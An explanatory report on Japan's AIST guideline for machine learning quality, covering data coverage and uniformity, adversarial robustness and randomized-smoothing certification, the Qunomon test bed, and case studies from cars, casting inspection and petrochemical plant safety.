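At level 1, developers choose sources and sampling methods that should avoid such bias, record what they did, and confirm that every case has enough data for training and testing. If a case has too little training data, they may loosen the coverage criterion, but they must record the missing cases and check them separately when they test the assembled system. At level 2, they estimate how often each value or case occurs, compare the data with that estimate, and look for bias inside each case, for instance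 by checking how the unlisted attributes are distributed. Level 3 requires developers to measure coverage inside each case. AIST does not prescribe a measure, but suggests looking for unexpected correlations between features.

Uniformity (B-2) means that each case appears in the data as often as it does in real use. A model trained on such data usually has the best average accuracy. But AIST estimates that Tokyo has snow on only one or two days a year, so a uniform set of 10,000 road pictures would contain only about 27 to 55 with snow. A self-driving car needs more, since misreading a signal in snow is dangerous. AIST gives a more extreme example in which a one-in-a-million event needs 100 training examples, so a uniform dataset would have to contain 100 million records.

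The practical solution is to collect extra examples of the rare danger, even though the dataset will then no longer reflect how often it occurs. This can make the model worse in ordinary conditions, which a car's developers may accept. For the shop, uniformity may matter more, because giving too much weight to two snowy days could make the forecasts worse for the rest of the year.

The grades for uniformity reflect this conflict. Under S1, developers confirm that the cases linked to a risk have enough data, and consider giving rare cases extra weight in training if the data fall short. S2 also requires them to plan the amount of data for each case in advance, based on its expected frequency. E1 and E2 repeat the requirements of the first two levels of coverage, but under E2 developers compare frequencies across the whole dataset instead of within each case. If a product needs both a safety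 grade and E2, its developers must examine how the extra weight on rare cases affects the other cases.

Developers can partly reduce the conflict because AIST allows the training data to have a different distribution from the test data. A team can train on many pictures of snow and measure average performance on a realistic mixture. The team still needs a separate test with enough pictures of snow to know how the model behaves in that dangerous case.

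Adequacy (B-3) concerns individual records. Developers need a written labelling policy that covers, for example, how small or hidden an object must be before labellers ignore it. They also decide in advance how to treat unusual records, which may be measurement errors or the rare cases most needed for training. From level 2, they consider ways to detect records that an attacker has planted, though AIST warns that no general method finds them before training.

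### Testing the trained model

Correctness (C-1) covers training a model and measuring how well it does on test data. The fourth edition sets no error rate at any level. At level 1, developers work out how much test data they need from trials or experience. If they will tolerate some mistakes, they decide how many and which kinds before testing. Level 2 adds a pass mark for the validation stage, in which developers compare and tune models before the final test. They also test on altered copies of real data where possible, and look inside the model for obvious errors. At level 3, they must link the component's tests to the tests of the whole system, especially for the riskiest cases.

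Setting a pass mark before testing stops a team from lowering it after a disappointing result, but the team can still set a low one from the start.

Stability (C-2) concerns inputs that the developers did not collect. A model can fit its training data too closely and fail on new inputs. It can also change its answer after an alteration too small to change the input's meaning. Dirt on a camera lens can cause this, and so can a small sticker that an attacker puts on a road sign. Inputs altered to fool a model are called adversarial examples.

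- Level 1 requires developers to record how they made the model more stable and how well it tolerates noise. AIST recommends standard training methods against over-fitting, and tests with random noise added to the inputs.
- Level 2 requires them to record how the model withstands adversarial examples, which software can generate for the purpose.
- Level 3 requires them to guarantee a certain stability on data outside the dataset.

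The step from level 2 to level 3 is much larger than the step before it. A test with adversarial examples shows only that a particular attack failed, and a stronger one may succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that better attacks later broke many defences that had done well in tests. A guarantee has to hold against every attack of a given size, including unknown ones.

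### How a stability guarantee works

AIST recommends versions of randomized smoothing that come with a proof for developers who smooth a model at level 3. The method works for classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. The developer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and has the model classify them all. The system then gives the most frequent answer. Because the noise is much larger than a small adversarial change, the change tends to have little effect on that answer.

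Cohen and colleagues proved how large a change this procedure can withstand. Let σ be the strength of the noise. Suppose the model gives its most frequent answer with a probability of at least pA, and any other answer with a probability of at most pB. The answer then stays the same for every change to the input that is smaller than

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives about 2.33 for 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

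The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture. An attacker who alters the picture moves the cloud, and some copies cross into a region where the model gives a different answer. The worst possible model has a flat boundary directly across the attacker's path. For that model, the share of copies with the original answer falls from 99 per cent to about 63 per cent when the attacker moves the cloud by 1.0. At 1.16 it reaches 50 per cent, and the majority can change. Every other model with the same pA and pB does at least as well, so the proof doesn't depend on the model's inner workings and applies even to very large networks.

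The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a distance of 1.0 allows a change of 255 to one pixel, 80 to each of ten pixels, 25 to each of 100 or 8 to each of 1,000. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers a faint change across a patch of 100 pixels, but not a black sticker of that size on a white sign.

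The developer cannot calculate pA exactly and has to estimate it from samples. To be 99.9 per cent sure that pA is at least 0.99, a developer would need 688 noisy copies that all get the same answer from the model. That is a lot of computation for a camera that has to certify each frame as it arrives. Developers can instead certify a sample of pictures before delivery, but these certificates do not cover the pictures the camera takes later.

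Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The certified accuracy in the table is the share of test photographs that the system classified correctly, with a guarantee that the answer would not change within the radius.

| Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
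| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. At a radius of 1.0, the system had a guaranteed correct answer for little more than a third of the pictures. A task with two classes, such as "person" and "no person", should be easier, but these results show how much accuracy a system can lose in exchange for a guarantee.

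The figures date from 2019, and researchers have since improved the method. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that reached larger radii by training on adversarial examples, work on regions of other shapes, and negative results on the limits of smoothing. Cohen and colleagues had already shown that their radius is the largest anyone can prove from pA and pB alone. To prove a larger one, developers need either a model that copes better with noise or knowledge of the model beyond pA and pB.

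Other methods examine the network itself and can determine exactly whether a harmful change exists within a given distance. As of 2019, none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the values a network computes on the way to its answer. The fourth edition still describes exact calculation as requiring a great deal of computation and limited by the size of the network. Approximate methods can handle larger networks, but the distance they guarantee to be safe is smaller than the true safe distance.

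None of these radii covers fog, dusk or a person in an unusual posture, since these change far more of the picture. The guarantee is also only that the answer won't change, so if the model mistakes a crouching worker for a crate, smoothing may certify that mistake.

At level 3, AIST accepts a second kind of guarantee, which states with a given confidence the maximum share of wrong answers over all inputs the component may receive. This is closer to what a factory wants to know. It also suits a sales forecast, for which the smoothing formula above makes little sense because the output is a number rather than a class. However, the limit holds only if the inputs in service follow the same distribution as the data used to calculate it, so it no longer applies if the factory changes its lighting or uniforms.

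Level 3 is therefore a strange requirement. AIST demands a guarantee of "certain" stability, but in the same passage it describes such techniques as still in the research stage and expects developers to use them at level 3 in the future. It also sets no minimum radius or maximum error rate, so a developer could arguably comply by certifying a tiny radius. The requirement applies from AISL 1, so it covers the supervised camera and even the unattended stock program.

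### Software and work in service

The guidelines treat the reliability of the ordinary code around the model as a separate quality (D-1). Developers usually train with open-source libraries, and a bug in one of them may stay hidden because training can adapt the model to it. Test results then look fine, although the model is worse than it should be. Fixing the bug later may disrupt the model, so AIST tells developers to check performance again after every library update. From level 2, they also have to test the model at the numerical precision of the device it will run on, or otherwise check that it behaves the same there, since small computers often run a reduced version of the model.

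After delivery, the company records the system's inputs and outputs, every modification, and changes in its surroundings (E-0). It also needs to notice when the model gets worse. One of the main causes is concept drift, a change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and right answers. A new shopping centre next door would cause concept drift for the sales forecast.

The best way to detect drift is to compare the model's answers with the right ones. The shop can do this easily, because the till shows the true sales the next day. The factory would need people to label samples by hand, since nobody records whether a person was in each picture. If this costs too much, the company can monitor the inputs and outputs instead, by testing statistically whether new pictures still resemble the training data or checking whether the model has become less confident. These checks can show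 that something has changed, but not whether the answers are wrong.

Retraining brings its own risk. AIST distinguishes between updates that developers test before releasing them and updates that a system makes to itself while running. A bad update can enter service directly in a self-updating system, so AIST suggests restricting the outputs to a safe range or returning to an earlier version when quality drops. The graded requirements (E-1) are:

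- At level 1, the company plans what to do if a change in the environment badly damages quality. It treats offline retraining like the original training, and limits a self-updating system where necessary.
- At level 2, it monitors the system for errors as far as the use allows. Before releasing an offline update, developers repeat the original tests to check that nothing has become worse. The company also watches a self-updating system regularly and must be able to act at once.
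- At level 3, monitoring is compulsory and has to respect privacy. A self-updating system must check each update internally and cancel it if quality falls too far, and the company must also be able to repair the system offline. For offline updates, developers use data from operation, the original test set and a regularly renewed one.

The renewed test set matters because a model can pass the old tests and still fail once conditions in the factory have changed. The original set shows whether the update broke something that used to work. According to AIST, customers mind such regressions a great deal, even if the new model is better on average.

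All of this depends on keeping data. If privacy rules or a contract prevent the company from storing pictures from the factory, it may no longer be able to test updates. AIST warns that the whole argument for the system's quality could then fail, so developers should find out before they start which data they can keep.

### What is missing above AISL 1

In the fourth edition, AIST leaves the extra requirements for AISL 2, 3 and 4 to future study. This applies to all nine graded qualities, including those beyond the data work, such as correctness, stability and maintenance.

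The gap matters most at AISL 2, the highest level AIST expects a machine learning component to have. The guidelines as written require no more data, no stricter coverage criterion and no larger certified radius at AISL 2 than at AISL 1. In IEC 61508, by contrast, the step from SIL 1 to SIL 2 cuts the permitted probability of failure on demand by a factor of ten.

Only the requirement for ordinary code can get stricter as the risk rises. Level 3 of software reliability requires SIL 1 or whatever SIL the system needs, so a SIL 2 system needs SIL 2 code. AIST could take this from IEC 61508, which already has graded methods for software, but no comparable methods existed for trained models. At AISL 2, the requirements therefore get stricter for the code, which engineers understand best, and stay the same for the model.

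At Level 3, developers are supposed to fit the coverage criterion to the severity of the risk, which is a good reason to use triple-wise coverage at AISL 2. But triple-wise coverage isn't required, so a client who wants more work done on an AISL 2 model than on an AISL 1 model has to write the difference into the contract.

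## Which tools test a system against the guideline?

AIST's main tool is Qunomon, an open-source test bed that NEDO funded under the same commission as the Guideline. On Qunomon's home page, AIST describes it as a way to test machine learning components and report on their quality in line with the Guideline. Companies run it on their own computers, so they can test confidential data without sending it to anyone.

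Qunomon runs separate test programs that measure quality, which AIST calls AITs (AI system test packages), and sorts their results by the Guideline's internal qualities. AIST also issued assessment sheets for developers to fill in, and technical reports on measurement methods.

### What a test package contains

Qunomon's *Terminology* defines the parts of a package. The test program sits in a Docker container, which bundles a program with the other software it needs so that it runs the same way on different computers. A file called the manifest describes the package to Qunomon. It lists the "inventories", each of which defines one type of input, such as a dataset or a trained model; the "reports", which are the values and graphs the test produces; and the "downloads", which hold intermediate results and other supplements.

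Anyone can write a package from AIST's template. The *Unit test* page of Qunomon's tutorial works through an example using the iris data, a classic table of flower measurements. The program reads a file named `tableconvert_csv_4nryby.csv`, and the parameter `mean_column_name` is set to `petal.width`, evidently the column to average. The program writes its result to `ait.output.json`. The developer then installs the package in Qunomon and runs it there.

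### From input to verdict

Qunomon's *Execution of quality assessment*, a chapter of the user manual, sets out the procedure:

1. The user registers the component, which usually consists of one or more models or datasets, and picks the guideline that applies to it.
2. The user enters the files to test as inventories.
3. The user creates a "test description", which names one package, one quality from the guideline, the package's parameters and the files.
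4. The user sets an acceptance criterion for each value the package will produce.
5. Qunomon runs the test and shows OK if the results meet all the criteria, NG ("no good") if any result misses its criterion, or ERR if the run fails for a technical reason.

The user, not the software, links a measurement to an internal quality in step 3 and chooses the threshold in step 4. The iris tutorial sets no pass mark. The average petal width in the standard table of 150 flowers is about 1.2 centimetres, so Qunomon would show OK if the user required at least 1.0 and NG if the user required at least 1.5.

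After the run, the user reviews the graphs and writes an opinion on the result. The user can also copy a test, run it on a new version of the model and compare the two results side by side. For the final report, the user selects tests, adds a general comment and receives a PDF arranged by the Guideline's qualities.

The user decides which tests and graphs go into the report, and nothing in the procedure prevents them from leaving out a failed test. They could also copy the failed test and give the copy a lower pass mark. Qunomon records which test a copy came from, so an inspector with access to the installation could notice this, but a customer with only the PDF might not.

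### Which qualities the packages cover

In March 2026, Qunomon's *List of published AITs* had 24 packages. Going by their descriptions, they cover the fourth edition's internal qualities as follows:

| Internal quality | What the packages measure | Packages |
|---|---|---|
| Problem domain analysis (A-1) | Answers to a checklist | 1 |
| Data design and datasets (A-2, B-1 to B-3) | Counts of attribute combinations, gaps between training and test data, variety of images, links between attributes and labels | 9 |
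| Correctness (C-1) | Accuracy of image classifiers and object detectors, errors of numerical forecasts, scores for generated text | 9 |
| Stability (C-2) | Loss of accuracy under adversarial examples, reactions to noisy or unfamiliar inputs | 5 |
| The other seven | None | 0 |

The division is rough because one measurement can apply to several qualities. The tests with adversarial examples also give some information about security. One of the dataset packages compares the brightness, contrast and exposure of two sets of pictures, so a factory could use it to check whether its camera's new pictures still resemble the training data. But someone would have to start that test each time, and the Guideline calls for regular monitoring.

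None of the 24 packages tests fairness or privacy. Qunomon's *List of preinstalled AITs*, an older list of 15, included a test of pair-wise coverage and a fairness test for datasets, which compared the average outcome for groups such as men and women. Nine of the 15, including these two, are missing from the newer list. One of the newer packages does measure combinations of conditions such as weather and time of day, but it compares the training data with the test data.

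Five of the nine correctness packages score text from language models. Four of them (BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr) compare the wording with a reference text, and the fifth, perplexity, measures how predictable the text is to a model. These scores are weak evidence of whether an answer is true or safe. For example, an instruction that leaves out the word "not" can match its reference almost perfectly.

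It is unclear whether anyone still maintained the code in 2026. Qunomon's old website listed 12 packages in 2025, all of which are on the list of 24, so the collection had grown. In May 2026, AIST still named the test bed among its achievements when it invited companies to join its industry association. Neither fact shows when a developer last changed the core software. The project had moved to its own account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where Qunomon had five forks (copies people make in order to change the code) in August 2025. Users can download the software without making a fork, so the number is a better guide to outside developers than to users.

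Qunomon's *Introduction* tells Linux users to open Docker's control socket to every account on the computer during installation. This effectively gives all those accounts administrator rights, so the instruction is better suited to a developer's own machine than to a shared company server with a client's data on it.

### The assessment sheets

Qunomon can record that a dataset passed a test, but developers also have to explain why they chose that dataset and that test. The assessment sheets in AIST's Reference Guide are for this purpose. AIST released them as an Excel file in April 2022. There are six:

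- The system requirement sheet records what the product is for and where people will use it.
- The risk assessment sheet lists the risks, an estimate of each, the countermeasures and the safety level required.
- The AI requirement sheet turns the countermeasures assigned to the model into requirements for data and model, with reasons.
- The dataset sheet shows how much data there is for each attribute, where the data came from and whether they are usable.
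- The model sheet records the training settings and the results of each trial.
- The maintenance sheet holds the plan for changes in service and a history of the changes made.

The output of each sheet is the input of the next, so a reader can trace a decision about the data back to the risk behind it. Colours mark the entries that developers must fill in at each stage, from the first feasibility trial to operation. Conventional hardware and software have no new sheet, because companies that work to functional safety standards already have documents for them.

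The Guide uses the example of an intelligent wheelchair, which detects people with a camera to avoid hitting them, to show how to fill in the dataset sheet. The wheelchair's developers used an existing model, YOLOv3, and analysed the public dataset behind it, COCO, which has 82,081 training images by their count. They listed the kinds of object in the pictures and counted the images of each kind at different levels of brightness. The resulting table shows, for example, whether there are enough dark pictures of people. The test bed can supply the values in the table and the model's accuracy for each attribute.

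In the same example, the engineers gave the model only a small role in safety. They wrote that AI could not yet avoid risks reliably, and set its maximum level at AISL 0.2, two steps below the AISL 2 that the Guideline allows. Any greater risk had to be reduced by other means, starting with a safer basic design.

### The experiments behind the measurements

AIST published its research on measuring quality as a companion to the Guideline. The third edition of the report, *機械学習品質評価・向上技術に関する報告書* (2023), covers work by AIST, the National Institute of Informatics, TechMatrix and Fujitsu from fiscal 2019 to 2022. The topics include tests for hidden bugs, limits on the error rate for unseen inputs, and the detection of adversarial examples. According to the report's introduction, not all methods for evaluating and improving the fourteen internal qualities are established.

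Masaki Onishi of AIST examined how much a model's accuracy depends on which data its developers happen to collect. The study was prompted by a remark in the project's discussions that industry would rather have a guaranteed accuracy of 80 per cent than 98 per cent that does not hold on a different dataset. Onishi mirrored and shifted the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, to produce 600,000 pictures. He treated these as all the possible inputs to the model.

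Onishi then divided the original pictures into 60 training sets of 1,000, with 100 pictures per class. He trained the same type of network on each set and tested each model on all 600,000 pictures. Accuracy averaged 38.52 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.21 points, and ranged from about 30 to about 42 per cent. A team with the worst set would have judged the method much more harshly than a team with the best one. Some of the spread may also come from randomness in training, which gives different results from run to run even on the same data.

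Onishi then compared 17 ways of altering training pictures to get more use out of them. Hiding parts of the pictures tended to raise the average accuracy and reduce the spread. Adding noise tended to lower the accuracy slightly but also reduced the spread, so a company that values predictability might still want it. He concluded that an evaluation should report the spread along with the average. These models had very little training data, though, and the spread would probably be smaller with thousands of pictures per class.

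One of Qunomon's packages is based on a similar idea. It splits a dataset at random and calculates one finished model's accuracy on each part, which shows whether the model does equally well on different samples of the test data. It cannot show how the model would have turned out with other training data, which was Onishi's question, because that requires training many models.

Shin Nakajima, the chair of the Guideline's committee, looked for bugs in the training software that an accuracy test would miss. He trained simple networks with a correct program and with a copy in which he had planted a defect. With 50 neurons in the middle layer, the networks from both programs had nearly the same accuracy on the test data, so both would have met an acceptance criterion based on accuracy.

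Nakajima then measured neuron coverage for each input, which is the share of neurons in the next-to-last layer whose output exceeds a threshold. Coverage alone did not distinguish the networks, since a defective one with 10 neurons and a sound one with 30 both had about 0.7. Its variation from input to input was more informative. On a set of damaged inputs, the standard deviation of coverage divided by its average was 0.0876 for the sound network and 0.2183 for the defective one. The defective network also had lower confidence in the right answer on those inputs.

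The experiment supports the Guideline's warning that training can hide a bug in the software. The ratio is harder to use as a test, because Nakajima had a sound program to compare with, while a developer who finds a value of 0.2183 in a new product does not know what a sound version would have given. None of the 24 packages calculates the ratio, and none covers the reliability of the software around the model.

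### What an OK establishes

An OK in Qunomon means that a model or dataset reached a particular value on a particular measure. This is useful evidence, and someone else with the same files and package should be able to reproduce it. It doesn't show that the developers thought of every condition that matters, or that the threshold was high enough.

The shop forecast shows both limits. Suppose its records include every pairing of weather with kind of day except those with snow. A pair-wise test would find 20 of the 25 pairs, or 80 per cent. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the dataset would pass even though the model has no data on snow. If the developers had forgotten to list snow, there would be only 20 pairs, and the same records would score 100 per cent.

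The manual advises users to choose thresholds by consulting the guideline, the component's requirements and the nature of the task. The Guideline doesn't set figures, so they have to come from the client's contract or the developers' own trials. Qunomon also lets users register their own guideline, so an industry that agreed on figures could publish them for its members to apply, though each user would still have to enter them by hand.

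To help developers catch forgotten conditions, AIST's Reference Guide tells them to write down as many attributes as possible, including those they do not expect to use, so that they can reconsider them if the model does badly in trials. Qunomon's checklist package can also reveal that a team skipped part of the analysis. Neither helps with conditions that nobody has considered.

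## Who has used the guideline, and what do the cases show?

AIST has applied the Guideline to five invented products in its Reference Guide, which also contains the assessment sheets and the wheelchair example. The Reference Guide came out in March 2022, and version 1.2 followed in December 2023. The products are a camera module for a self-driving car, an inspection system for metal castings, a system that reads handwritten postal codes, a house price forecast and an unmanned transport vehicle. For all but the vehicle, AIST wrote a fictional client's requirements and then acted as the contractor, building a real model from public data and assessing it against the internal qualities with real measurements.

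The cases are based on the second edition of the Guideline. AIST warns that their quality work falls short of the products' targets because little useful data was available, and that their risk analyses concentrate on safety at the expense of fairness and privacy.

### A camera module for a car

In the first example, a carmaker wants a car that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. The module has to locate people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs, and recognise conditions such as rain or darkness, using pictures from one front camera. Other systems in the car use this output to decide whether cruise control is safe and whether to warn the driver.

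The case study specified ASIL D, the strictest of the car industry's four safety levels, and translated it into AISL 4. It added AIPL 2 for performance and AIFL 0 for fairness. But it also described the expected harm as a serious injury that a person monitoring could prevent, and the Guideline's table gives AISL 1 for that. In footnotes, the Reference Guide's editors considered a level below 1 reasonable for the module, since the rest of the car would have to provide most of the safety. The document therefore contains two very different levels for one product, and neither matches the table. This matters because the Guideline has only moderate requirements for AISL 0.2 and none yet for AISL 4.

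The study used BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images. It was the only one of the 13 datasets compared that had both weather labels and 2D bounding boxes around objects. It lacked labels for other conditions the study needed, so the researchers calculated brightness from the pixels and labelled road surface, obstacles and pedestrian position by hand on 10,000 images, since labelling all 100,000 would have taken too long.

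They demonstrated the coverage check on about 2,000 pictures with seven attributes, which have 54,000 possible combinations of values. Pair-wise coverage requires only 492 pairs of values (the paper gives 542). They checked one of the 21 pairings of attributes, brightness with traffic lights, and found pictures for 16 of its 18 pairs of values. They did not check the other pairings because they found the work too laborious. A program can count pairs in seconds, so the labour was presumably in labelling the pictures and deciding what to do about the gaps.

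Instead, they listed 12 dangerous combinations by hand, such as rain at night with a pedestrian on the road, and set a threshold of 100 pictures. This is closer to the Guideline's level 1 than to the level 3 that their AISL required.

They also listed eight combinations that they considered impossible and wanted to remove from the training data, including a pedestrian on the carriageway of a motorway. Two of the 2,000 pictures had these labels, which they treated as a probable labelling error. But a driver whose car has broken down may well walk on a motorway, so the combination is rare and deadly rather than impossible.

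### What the car module's tests measured

The writers scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. One of the better models, YOLOv4, scored 62.3 per cent. To improve it, they removed small objects, whose overlapping boxes they regarded as noise, and trained it again:

| Objects removed | mAP, all objects | Average precision, people |
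|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 51.2% |
| Up to 10 × 10 pixels | 64.2% | 55.8% |
| Up to 20 × 20 pixels | 69.7% | 60.2% |
| Up to 30 × 30 pixels | 72.9% | 62.5% |
| Up to 40 × 40 pixels | 58.8% | 49.7% |
| Up to 50 × 50 pixels | 45.2% | 38.3% |

The gain of more than ten points overstates the improvement, because small objects were also left out of the validation data, which made the test easier. Small objects include distant people, whom a car needs to detect early. The goal was an mAP high enough for ASIL D, but the study had no rule for converting one into the other.

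A test on another image dataset, nuImage, was more informative. YOLOv4 trained on BDD100K scored 54.6 per cent there, against 61.3 per cent for the same model trained on nuImage itself. Rare conditions were harder to assess. Only 27 images showed fog in a residential area, and a search of additional data produced 21 more. On the original 27, the detector scored 57.6 per cent for cars and zero for people. The researchers did not trust these figures because the sample was so small.

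They had the most trouble with stability. They tried to make adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, a standard technique, but it failed on YOLO because YOLO has three parallel output layers. Several workarounds also failed. They then attacked a different network, which was too slow to use in a car, and assumed that YOLO had the same weak spots.

They also changed one pixel of an object at a time and checked whether the detector still recognised it. In eight hours on a powerful server, this test covered 340 objects. At that rate, testing the whole training set would have taken nearly three and a half years.

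### Inspecting metal castings

In the simpler casting example, a manufacturer wants a camera above the production line to pick out defective parts. The example assigns AISL 0 for harm to people, since no injuries were expected, and AISL 0.2 for economic harm, since a missed defect would lower profits slightly and a person monitoring could prevent it. Both levels match the Guideline's tables. Performance was set at AIPL 1 and fairness at AIFL 0.

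The data were 7,348 greyscale pictures of pump impellers, which their makers had labelled only as defective or sound. The client had also asked for the type of defect, to help maintain its machines, but the labels don't give it. The pictures were described by brightness, contrast and exposure. Dividing each of these measures into ten ranges gave 1,000 combinations, but they describe the photograph and not the size or kind of defect.

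A small neural network reached 97.9 per cent accuracy, or 15 mistakes on the 715 test pictures. The client wanted few missed defects and few false alarms. If all 15 mistakes were missed defects, the system would let through 3.3 per cent of the defective parts. If all were false alarms, it would reject 5.7 per cent of the sound ones. The paper explains how to calculate both rates but reports the accuracy instead.

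To make the model more stable, they deleted the most unusual training pictures and retrained it. The average size of the smallest change that altered the model's answer rose from 1.91 to 1.97, about 3.5 per cent. For the most fragile picture, it was only 0.024, too small to see. Deleting unusual pictures also conflicts with the Guideline's requirement for more data on rare cases. The car chapter used the same method and conceded that it can make a model less robust.

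### What AIST's examples are worth as evidence

These examples show that engineers can follow the Guideline from requirements to measurements and find real gaps in doing so, such as the lack of foggy pictures. They are weaker evidence that other people would apply it correctly. Both chapters at some point treat uniformity, one of the nine internal qualities, as having similar amounts of data for each label or case. In the Guideline it means that the proportions match those in real use, as an editor notes in a footnote to the car chapter. If contributors to AIST's own guide misread this quality, a company with no contact with the committee may do so too.

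The levels also vary oddly between products. The postal code reader, whose mistakes send letters to the wrong address, is at AISL 1, while the wheelchair's engineers allowed at most AISL 0.2 for a model that detects people. Both chapters omit the check on individual records (B-3), and they cover maintenance mostly in general terms because a fictional product has no time in service.

### The plant safety guideline

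Companies used a version of the Guideline that METI, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, and the Fire and Disaster Management Agency adapted for petroleum and chemical plants. Their joint council, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, issued this version in November 2020 and published a revised edition, *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, in March 2021.

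The council was worried about ageing plants and a shortage of safety staff. Operators had tried AI that could help, but hesitated to use it on critical equipment. One plant owner told the council that it would leave only non-critical equipment to AI, and that such equipment might not need maintenance anyway. The ministries' slides introducing the guideline also list the difficulty of explaining the safety of AI to local authorities and residents.

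The council adopted AIST's method from the first edition, including the three layers of quality and eight internal qualities. It kept two external qualities, safety (which it calls risk avoidance) and performance. Its safety scale stops at AISL 1, below the levels that AIST left unfinished. A plant owner and its supplier set an AISL of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1 and an AIPL of 0, 1 or 2, then look up the internal quality level that these require.

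The council's main example is a system that checks many sensor readings for early signs of trouble that would otherwise become apparent 20 or 30 minutes to a few days later. The system should raise the alarm early enough for staff to prevent an accident, but not so often that checking the alarms takes up their time. For safety, the model should miss as few signs as possible and report the place and severity correctly. For performance, it should make few misjudgements. The council provisionally set AISL 0.1 and AIPL 1, which lead to level 1 for internal quality.

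At that level, the developers must sample normal operation thoroughly but do not have to cover abnormal operation. This is practical because a well-run plant has few accidents to learn from, but it makes the main safety requirement hard to check. If the plant had records of ten past abnormalities and the model detected all of them, the developers could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses no more than about 26 per cent of abnormalities.

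### The companies that filled in the forms

For the revision, the council published seven completed assessments, which FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* describes as based on actual assessments under the guideline. The council's *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021) names the companies:

| Purpose of the system | Companies |
|---|---|
| Predicting the thickness of pipe walls | Yokogawa Electric |
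| Diagnosing pipes from pictures | Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC |
| Diagnosing worn equipment | Yokogawa Electric |
| Detecting early signs of abnormality | Chiyoda Corporation and Seibu Oil |
| Detecting early signs of abnormality | JGC |
| Optimising plant operation | ENEOS and Preferred Networks |
| Optimising plant operation | Yokogawa Electric and JSR |

Yokogawa's first system uses process data to estimate how much metal a pipe has lost to corrosion. It is meant to catch rapid corrosion between regular inspections and to avoid unnecessary measurements and replacements. Maintenance staff see the predicted thickness along with other sensor data and decide whether to measure the pipe. A wrong prediction therefore doesn't affect the plant directly, but one that overstates the pipe's thickness could still lead staff to skip a measurement they needed.

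These seven cases are better evidence of use than AIST's invented products, because companies applied the method to their own systems. NEDO wanted three company cases from the quality project, and these exceed that number if uses of an adapted version count. However, the council selected and published them only four months after the first edition, and Yokogawa took part in three of the seven. The assessments record how a company set its levels and checked its model, but not how the system performed over the following years.

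In their summary of the revision, the ministries wrote that use of the guideline had progressed since November 2020, but they did not give the number of plants using it. In a notice dated 17 November 2020, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency sent the guideline to prefectures and large cities explicitly as advice, and it also informed industry associations. The guideline therefore reached many organisations that did not have to follow it.

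Engineers in the nuclear industry have since taken the plant guideline, which applies AIST's method to petrochemical plants, as a starting point. In *Development of basic concept of quality management of the use of AI/ML*, Kawai, Onodera and colleagues drafted a simplified way of setting the AISL for nuclear plants, where the risks differ from those in general industry. In a companion paper, Kashimata and colleagues compared the quality requirements of petrochemical and nuclear plants. Both groups presented their work in September 2024, when the method for nuclear plants was still a draft, according to the programme for *Machine Learning 1* (2024), an Atomic Energy Society of Japan conference session.

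The AI Quality Management Initiative, the industry association around AIST's work, has published more recent accounts from companies in its casebook, *WG2 2025 年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), which starts with the evaluation of generative AI.

### The AI Guidelines for Business

METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications publish the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), which give general advice to every company that develops, provides or uses AI. The current version, 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026. The main text sets out principles, and the appendix collects ways to put them into practice.

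The ministries organise the advice by ten principles, such as safety, fairness and transparency, and by three roles: developer, provider and business user. Their framework does not include AIST's three layers or its levels. Under both approaches, precautions should be proportionate to the risk, but the ministries leave each company to work out what that means, whereas AIST provides tables for it.

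The casting chapter and the appendix to the ministries' AI Guidelines for Business describe similar products. In the appendix, a manufacturer uses a model developed by an outside firm to find faulty parts. The ministries use the example to explain which company has which role, while the casting chapter uses its example to set levels and work out what data was needed. A company could follow the ministries' advice without ever choosing an AISL, so growing use of the AI Guidelines for Business would not show that companies are using AIST's method.

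### What a fair comparison would need

None of AIST's examples or the council's assessments compares a project that followed the method with a similar one that did not, so a good result may come from the method, from capable engineers or from an easy task. The examples and assessments also do not show how many extra hours the method takes.

AIST could answer this directly with a trial. It could give several development teams the same requirements and data, have half of them follow the Guideline, and test all the models on data that no team has seen. It would count mistakes both overall and in the dangerous cases, and record the hours each team spent.

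Masaki Onishi found a standard deviation of 2.2 points between models with different training sets, which gives a rough idea of how large such a trial would need to be. If teams varied by that much, the trial would need about ten teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point difference. Real teams also differ in skill, so the number would probably be higher.

Two cheaper studies would help. Several assessors could independently set the levels for the same ten products, which would show how often they agree. Plant operators could also introduce the method at different sites in different years and count missed faults, false alarms and inspection hours before and after. Accidents are too rare to compare over a few years.

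### Paperwork, small firms and certification

One objection to the Guideline is the amount of work it requires. In the car example, even a small coverage check was judged too laborious, and a firm with few engineers and no large computer would find it harder. The companies in the plant assessments are mostly large, so the assessments provide little evidence about small firms.

The amount of work depends on the risk and the stage of the project. The Reference Guide lets a team in an early trial work on the model alone, and allows companies to adapt the assessment sheets. The plant guideline's revision added explanations to the form, a set of questions and answers, and seven completed examples that firms can use as patterns. These measures help most at the lower levels and less at AISL 1, where the developers must guarantee some stability on unseen data.

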